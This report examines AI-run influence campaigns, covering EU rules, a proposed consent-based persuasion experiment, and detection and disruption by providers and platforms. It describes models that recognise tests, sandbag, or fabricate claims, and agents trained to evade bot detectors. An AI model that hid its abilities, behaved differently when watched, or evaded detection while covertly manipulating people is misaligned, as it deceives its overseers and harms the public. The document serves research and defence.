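The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The others are cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI signed it, so it is still committed to assessing manipulation even though it dropped persuasion from its own list of tracked risks. Anthropic's two tiers come from the framework it uses to comply with the Code and with a California law on frontier AI.

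Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, or is intended to do so. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

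The ban depends on what a system does, not on its test scores. It would almost certainly allow the residents' open campaign for the bus lane. The car-park owner's invented neighbours are deceptive, but a regulator would also have to show that they distorted residents' decisions and caused significant harm. Losing a bus lane might not count as significant harm. For many covert campaigns, the effect on behaviour would be the hardest to prove, because it requires the same evidence of persuasion that researchers have struggled to collect.

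### Testing the loop on volunteers

None of these tests measures whether an agent becomes more persuasive by learning from people's responses. Researchers could test this with volunteers and a harmless topic, such as whether public libraries should shelve novels by genre or by author. They would tell participants that an AI system would try to change their opinion, and that they could leave at any time and still be paid.

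Each participant rates their agreement with shelving by genre from 0 to 100, reads one message and rates it again. The agent writes four messages, and 100 people read each. It then receives the average change in opinion for each message and writes four more. After four rounds, it writes one final message and the software shuts it down. Three versions of the agent would do the same amount of writing:

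| Version | What the agent receives after each round |
|---|---|
| Fixed | No results |
| Shuffled | The results of an adaptive campaign, attached to its own unrelated messages |
| Adaptive | The results of its own messages |

As in the simulated experiment proposed earlier, the shuffled version shows how much of any gain comes from having another chance to think. It reuses existing numbers, so it needs no participants until the end. People who have seen none of the earlier messages then read the final messages from all three versions, which removes the winner's curse. A control group reads something unrelated.

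#### How many campaigns the test needs

Running one campaign of each version wouldn't be enough, even with a million participants. One agent might happen to think of an excellent argument in the first round. The researchers need many separate campaigns, and the uncertainty in the difference between two versions is

standard error = √[(2 ÷ J) × (c² + p² ÷ m)]

Here J is the number of campaigns per version, m is the number of people who read each final message, c is how much the campaigns' true effects vary, and p is how much people's answers vary. The earlier examples assumed a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8, which makes p 15 points.

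If c is one point, which is a guess, the standard error has to be no more than about 0.36 to detect a difference of that size reliably. Thirty campaigns of each version, with 250 people reading each final message, would be enough. Fifteen would be too few, however many people took part.

The four rounds of adaptive campaigns would need 48,000 people. The final comparison would need 22,500 for the three versions and, say, 7,500 for the control group. The total would be 78,000 people, about as many as in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. At $2.50 per person, the study would cost about $195,000.

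The gain from feedback might still be too small to detect. If the first four messages differ by one point in their true effects, choosing the one that appears best would gain about 0.6 points on average, so the agent would have to keep improving in later rounds to gain a full point. If the adaptive version didn't do better, the researchers could rule out a large advantage from this kind of feedback but not a small one.

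A positive result would show that the loop can work when the agent receives measurements of belief, but not that it can work with likes instead.

#### Consent and other safeguards

Consent makes the test ethical, but a test on people who know that an AI is trying to persuade them can't show how they would respond to an AI posing as a neighbour. The Reddit experiment avoided this problem by deceiving people, and the reaction to it is a good reason not to repeat the method. Researchers can test whether feedback makes an agent more persuasive without hiding that it is an AI.

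A harmless topic also has drawbacks. Few people have strong opinions about library shelves, so they may be easier to persuade than voters in a heated election, though they may also be less attentive. But the topic protects participants if the messages work too well. An ordinary commercial model should also work for the test, so independent researchers wouldn't need a version with its safeguards removed.

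The agent might start making things up if false claims raised its scores. A researcher could approve every message, but then the agent would no longer be running the campaign on its own. Software could instead check each draft against a list of agreed facts and block any that contradicted it, while a researcher watched and could stop the test. Researchers could also count the blocked drafts in each round to see whether feedback from people encourages deception, as feedback from simulated listeners often did.

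Limiting the campaign to four rounds gives such habits less time to develop and prevents researchers from continuing until the adaptive agent happens to be ahead. At the end, the researchers would explain the experiment to participants and correct any errors the software had missed. They would ask the library question again a month later.

The results could help someone plan a covert campaign, particularly if they showed how to present feedback to an agent. Researchers could publish the size of the effect and withhold the software. If feedback turned out to add little, defenders could concentrate on how campaigns reach people.

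#### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in a real campaign. It might refuse more often because training has made it careful when watched, or less often because nobody can be hurt in a test. Smith and colleagues noted both possibilities but did not control for either.

Anthropic looks for a model's awareness of being tested with tools that read its internal activity. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. In the company's audits of general behaviour, 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for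 giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The audits are separate from the influence-campaign test, so the percentages don't apply to it directly. But a simulated social network full of Claude-written users may be at least as easy to recognise as a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, and lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

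A model could also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. Anthropic found no cases of this when it monitored Mythos 5.1. However, the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed. If its reasoning shows no sign of deliberate failure, that is weaker evidence that it was trying than it would be for a less capable model.

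The volunteer test reduces the problem because its audience is real, so the agent has no fake users to detect. Researchers could also tell every agent that it was in a study. All three versions would then have the same information, and awareness of the study could explain a difference between them only if it affected an agent with useful feedback more than it affected the others.

The researchers could check for that by leaving the statement out of half the campaigns and seeing whether the adaptive version's advantage changed. But with thirty campaigns per version, this check would reliably detect only a change of at least about two points, twice the effect the main test is designed to find.

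## Detecting and disrupting campaigns that adapt

The car-park owner's agent has to plan the campaign, open accounts for its two hundred invented neighbours, post in their names and read the replies. Different people can see different parts, so they can interrupt the loop at different steps.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Planning, writing and any results the operator asks the model to analyse | Refuse requests, close accounts, alert other companies |
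| Platform | Accounts, devices, posting times, views and clicks | Remove accounts, show posts to fewer people, limit engagement data |
| Outside researchers | Public posts and similarities between accounts | Expose the campaign, alert the companies |
| Audience | The message and the name on it | Ignore it, report it, argue back |

### Providers and open-weight models

Providers can act first, sometimes before a campaign has posted anything. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the nine influence operations described in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), built automatic detection based on the operators' habits, and shared identifying details with other companies. Sharing helps because each company sees only part of a campaign. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets, and another led Meta to the invented International Burke Institute.

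Closing accounts may not stop a determined operator. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts. The company says it interrupted several operations before they found an audience. But most influence operations attract few people anyway, so a small audience doesn't show that the bans worked.

An operator who uses an open-weight model avoids these measures, because no provider can read the prompts or close the account. Olejnik therefore argues that defenders should focus less on access to models and more on finding campaigns and the infrastructure that coordinates them.

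This could work because the messages still have to reach people, usually through somebody's platform. Meta describes platform defences as a bottleneck for AI-enabled operations, but adds that the defenders' advantage is "likely not indefinite". The argument is also weaker for platforms that do little, such as Telegram, which moderates lightly. And the operations that spread furthest did so through radio stations and news sites, which social media companies don't control.

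Restricting open-weight models would also hurt defenders. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), a study of detection on Telegram, used an open-weight model so that other researchers could repeat the work without a commercial service.

### Why single posts reveal little

One way to find an AI-run account is to check whether AI wrote its posts. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested this on 505,159 AI-written posts about 11 controversial topics, mixed with real tweets. A detector trained on examples from the same model identified posts by an ordinary GPT-4o with 99.9% accuracy. When the researchers first trained GPT-4o on real tweets, accuracy fell to 71.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

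A defender would rarely have examples from the campaign's own model. Without such examples, no ready-made detector scored above 61% on posts from models trained on tweets. In a separate test, 250 people scored 54%.

Even a perfect detector of AI text wouldn't show whether a campaign is deceptive. The residents' group also uses AI to write its adverts, and Dawkins and colleagues note that AI can help people post in a language they don't write well. The car-park owner's campaign is deceptive because one person is posing as two hundred, and it would still be deceptive if every post were accurate and written by a person.

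### Looking at accounts together

An account's history is harder to fake than its text. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested detectors based on each, using 2,432 Twitter accounts. The one that used details such as age, followers and profile settings ranked a random bot as more suspicious than a random person 97.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the one that used text. But 46% of the human accounts and 1% of the bots had a verified badge, so the people in this old dataset were unusually prominent and probably easy to distinguish. Age can also mislead. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that somebody had probably stockpiled to look established when used.

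Defenders can also compare how accounts' behavior changes over time. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) turned each account's posts, replies, reshares and pauses into a string of symbols, then measured how much each stretch differed from the ones before it. Ordinary users changed moderately, while bots tended to change very little or a great deal. Accounts in the same campaign changed in very similar ways, even when each looked normal on its own. But some campaigns' accounts were hard to tell from ordinary users, perhaps because real people ran some of them.

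*Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review, makes the general point that studying accounts in isolation can hide coordination. The French agency's 70 news sites looked independent until Anthropic noticed that they had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. They also used the same web hosting.

Tian and Rizoiu compared these kinds of evidence on 20 campaigns that Twitter exposed between 2018 and 2021. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a detector misses campaign accounts or flags ordinary ones. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 in these tests.

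| Evidence the detector uses | Familiar campaigns | Campaign by an unfamiliar country or group | Simulated agents that had practised evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Similar behaviour across accounts | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Text and connections between accounts | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Each account's history, after training against adaptive agents | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

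The four detectors perform almost equally well on familiar campaigns, but the text detector does no better than guessing on unfamiliar ones. A high score on old data is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work against a new operator.

### When the campaign adapts

Detectors learn from the behavior of campaigns that platforms have already caught. If a later campaign behaves differently, the detector's rule no longer fits, even if nobody meant to evade it. An agent that adapts can speed this up, because each removed account gives it information about the rule. A platform can reveal less by removing a whole network at once, but the accounts then stay active while it investigates.

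Defenders can also train detectors to catch agents that adapt. Tian and Rizoiu trained simulated agents and detectors against each other in turns, then trained one detector on all the resulting agents, from the easiest to the hardest to catch. It missed 15% of adaptive agents, while a detector trained only on past campaigns missed 43%. Their false alarm rates were similar, at 10% and 12%. When the researchers trained new agents specifically to evade the finished detector, it missed only 18% to 23% of them.

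The improvement came from the training, since a similar detector trained only on past campaigns scored 0.62 on unfamiliar operators and 0.28 on the agents that had practised evasion. However, the adaptive agents were simulations based on campaigns that predate modern language models, so the error rates may not apply to current agents.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is also too high for automatic bans. Suppose 20,000 accounts discuss the bus lane, including the owner's 200. At these error rates, the detector would catch 170 fake neighbours and wrongly flag about 1,980 real residents. Investigators could start from the flagged accounts, but only about one in thirteen would be fake.

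A feedback loop can also make a campaign easier to detect. Agents that Tian and Rizoiu trained only to seek engagement learned to reshare emotional posts rapidly, as many past campaigns had done. As training continued, a fixed detector's score rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Agents rewarded for both engagement and evasion were harder to catch.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Antonakaki and Ioannidis added invented campaigns to real messages from 195 Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They knew which channels were fake, so they could count every error. Detectors that looked for one surface sign, such as identical text, worked only when a campaign showed that sign. Comparing the meaning of messages, including across languages, worked much better.

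A detector set to catch 80% of the fake channels wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real ones when campaigns repeated their story often. For the hardest of the quieter campaigns, it wrongly flagged 16.6% of the real channels, or about thirty, while catching eight fake ones.

The detector made these mistakes more often for some political groups than for others. It flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels and 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones. It flagged none of the Israeli channels, but there were only eight. Channels that share material from the same news sources resemble each other even when nobody is coordinating them, so a platform that relied on this detector could silence one political community more than another.

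Honest campaigns also coordinate their posts. If a cycling club asks its members to post about the bus lane on the same evening, their posts will share a slogan, a link and a time. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that coordinated patterns don't always come from manipulation. A platform therefore also needs evidence of deception, such as signs that one person controls accounts presented as belonging to unrelated people.

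Language is another source of error. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, recommends testing detectors separately for each language and dialect, with local speakers judging idioms and coded expressions. The Telegram study covered only English and Russian.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested detectors on campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, and every detector failed. One language model played all the ordinary channels, and their messages were about 40 times as similar to each other as those of real channels. Detectors tested in simulated networks may therefore look worse than they are. But the same problem could appear on real platforms if ordinary users use AI to write more of their posts.

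Some ordinary channels in the simulation also repeated the campaign's story, and the detector flagged many of them as part of the campaign. A platform using the detector could therefore ban real residents who believed the fake neighbours and repeated their story.

### What happens after a removal

Meta removes accounts for deceptive behaviour rather than for what they post. It says it found all the networks in its August report through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, even though they all used AI. This shows that such detection can work against AI-assisted campaigns, but not how many campaigns it misses.

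The campaigns also tend to return. Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation that Meta tracks, buys large numbers of adverts, though Meta says it usually blocks them before anyone sees them. The adverts stopped in late January 2026, then reappeared in March, aimed at Hungary shortly before an election there. The groups behind them also started several smaller campaigns, one of which had about 1,300 followers on its Facebook pages. The report concludes that disrupting threats pushes them elsewhere and rarely eliminates them.

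Meta argues that constant pressure lowers the quality and reach of these campaigns. This is plausible, but Meta is judging its own work, and nobody knows how Doppelganger would have performed without the removals.

### Cutting off the feedback

Platforms could also leave an account in place but make it harder for an agent to learn. The following estimates come from the arithmetic of testing, not from trials on a platform.

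#### Hiding or delaying engagement figures

If a platform released figures three days late, the bus-lane agent could complete only four rounds in two weeks instead of one a day. It would lose little, because it has enough viewers for only three proper comparisons. A week's delay would hurt it more, leaving time for only one informed revision. Delays would slow a large campaign more, since it has enough viewers to learn something every day.

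An agent that loses access to counts of likes and clicks could still read public replies or run a survey. The loss might not even make its messages less persuasive, because the message that gets the most likes and clicks can differ from the one that persuades best.

The delay would disadvantage everyone who uses the figures honestly, including charities and small shops. Hiding public counts would also make it harder for researchers to see how far a campaign had spread. A platform could limit the delay to new or unverified accounts, but this would still affect genuine newcomers and people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

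#### Removing fake engagement

Fake likes and comments can push a post up a feed that ranks by engagement, so removing them should reduce a campaign's reach. Removing them could also give the campaign more accurate feedback. Without the fake views on their dashboards, the Malaysian platform's operators would have had a better idea of what real people liked. Removal is probably still worthwhile, since reach seems to matter more than wording. But platforms will sometimes delete the likes of genuine supporters who act together.

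#### Verifying people and labelling automation

An AI agent would find it much harder to invent two hundred neighbours if every account required proof of identity. But the same rule could silence a shopkeeper who doesn't want the council to know her views, or an Iranian dissident who could be arrested for expressing theirs. A platform could confirm that each account belongs to a different person without publishing names, but users would have to trust whoever held the records. Verification also wouldn't stop real people from posting messages that a central AI system had written for them, a practice Olejnik and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda".

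Labels for automated accounts burden honest users less, and would let a platform remove an unlabelled bot without judging its opinions. But the car-park owner would not use them, and if the platform applied labels itself by checking the text, it would label many people as bots. Judging by Chen and colleagues' results, a label may not make a bot's arguments less persuasive, but it could stop residents from mistaking two hundred bots for neighbours.

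#### Opening data to researchers

Much detection research relies on old data. Dawkins and colleagues used tweets from before March 2022, partly because X has since put its research access behind a paywall. Tian and Rizoiu used campaigns that ended by 2021. Telegram publishes no data on accounts it removes. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a 2026 survey, it is an open question how detection methods will perform on real social media, where conditions change and opponents try to defeat detection.

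More recent data, particularly complete histories, would help with detection. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) found that a method that tracked users' changing behaviour consistently beat methods that treated it as fixed, when tested on one Iranian and one Chinese operation.

However, data that exposes a campaign can also expose its critics. Anthropic banned a company that was using Claude to sort Iranian social media users by location, demographic group and political leaning. Platforms would therefore have to check who receives the data and remove personal details, including some that researchers need to link accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis limited the risk by collecting data only from public channels and releasing message identifiers without the text.

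### Warning people and answering back

Telling residents to look out for AI-written posts probably won't help much, because people are poor at recognising them. It could also make residents suspicious of real neighbours. A specific warning that the car-park owner runs certain accounts would be more useful, because residents could then allow for the owner's interest. But somebody has to identify the accounts first, and the warning has to reach the people who saw the posts.

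Platforms can contact users after they remove a network. Meta did this with terrorist networks, sending prevention messages to young users it considered at risk, including people who had interacted with the removed accounts. The messages reached about 130,000 people in Pakistan and 20,000 in Colombia. Meta doesn't report whether the messages changed what anyone believed or did.

There is better evidence that replies can weaken a message. In Donati and Song's experiments, hostile comments turned people against the posts' position, and critics of a covert campaign could have the same effect. But the comments also increased engagement, which could lead a platform to show the posts to more people. A resident who wants to answer a fake neighbour may therefore do better to write a separate post, if the people who saw the original will see it.
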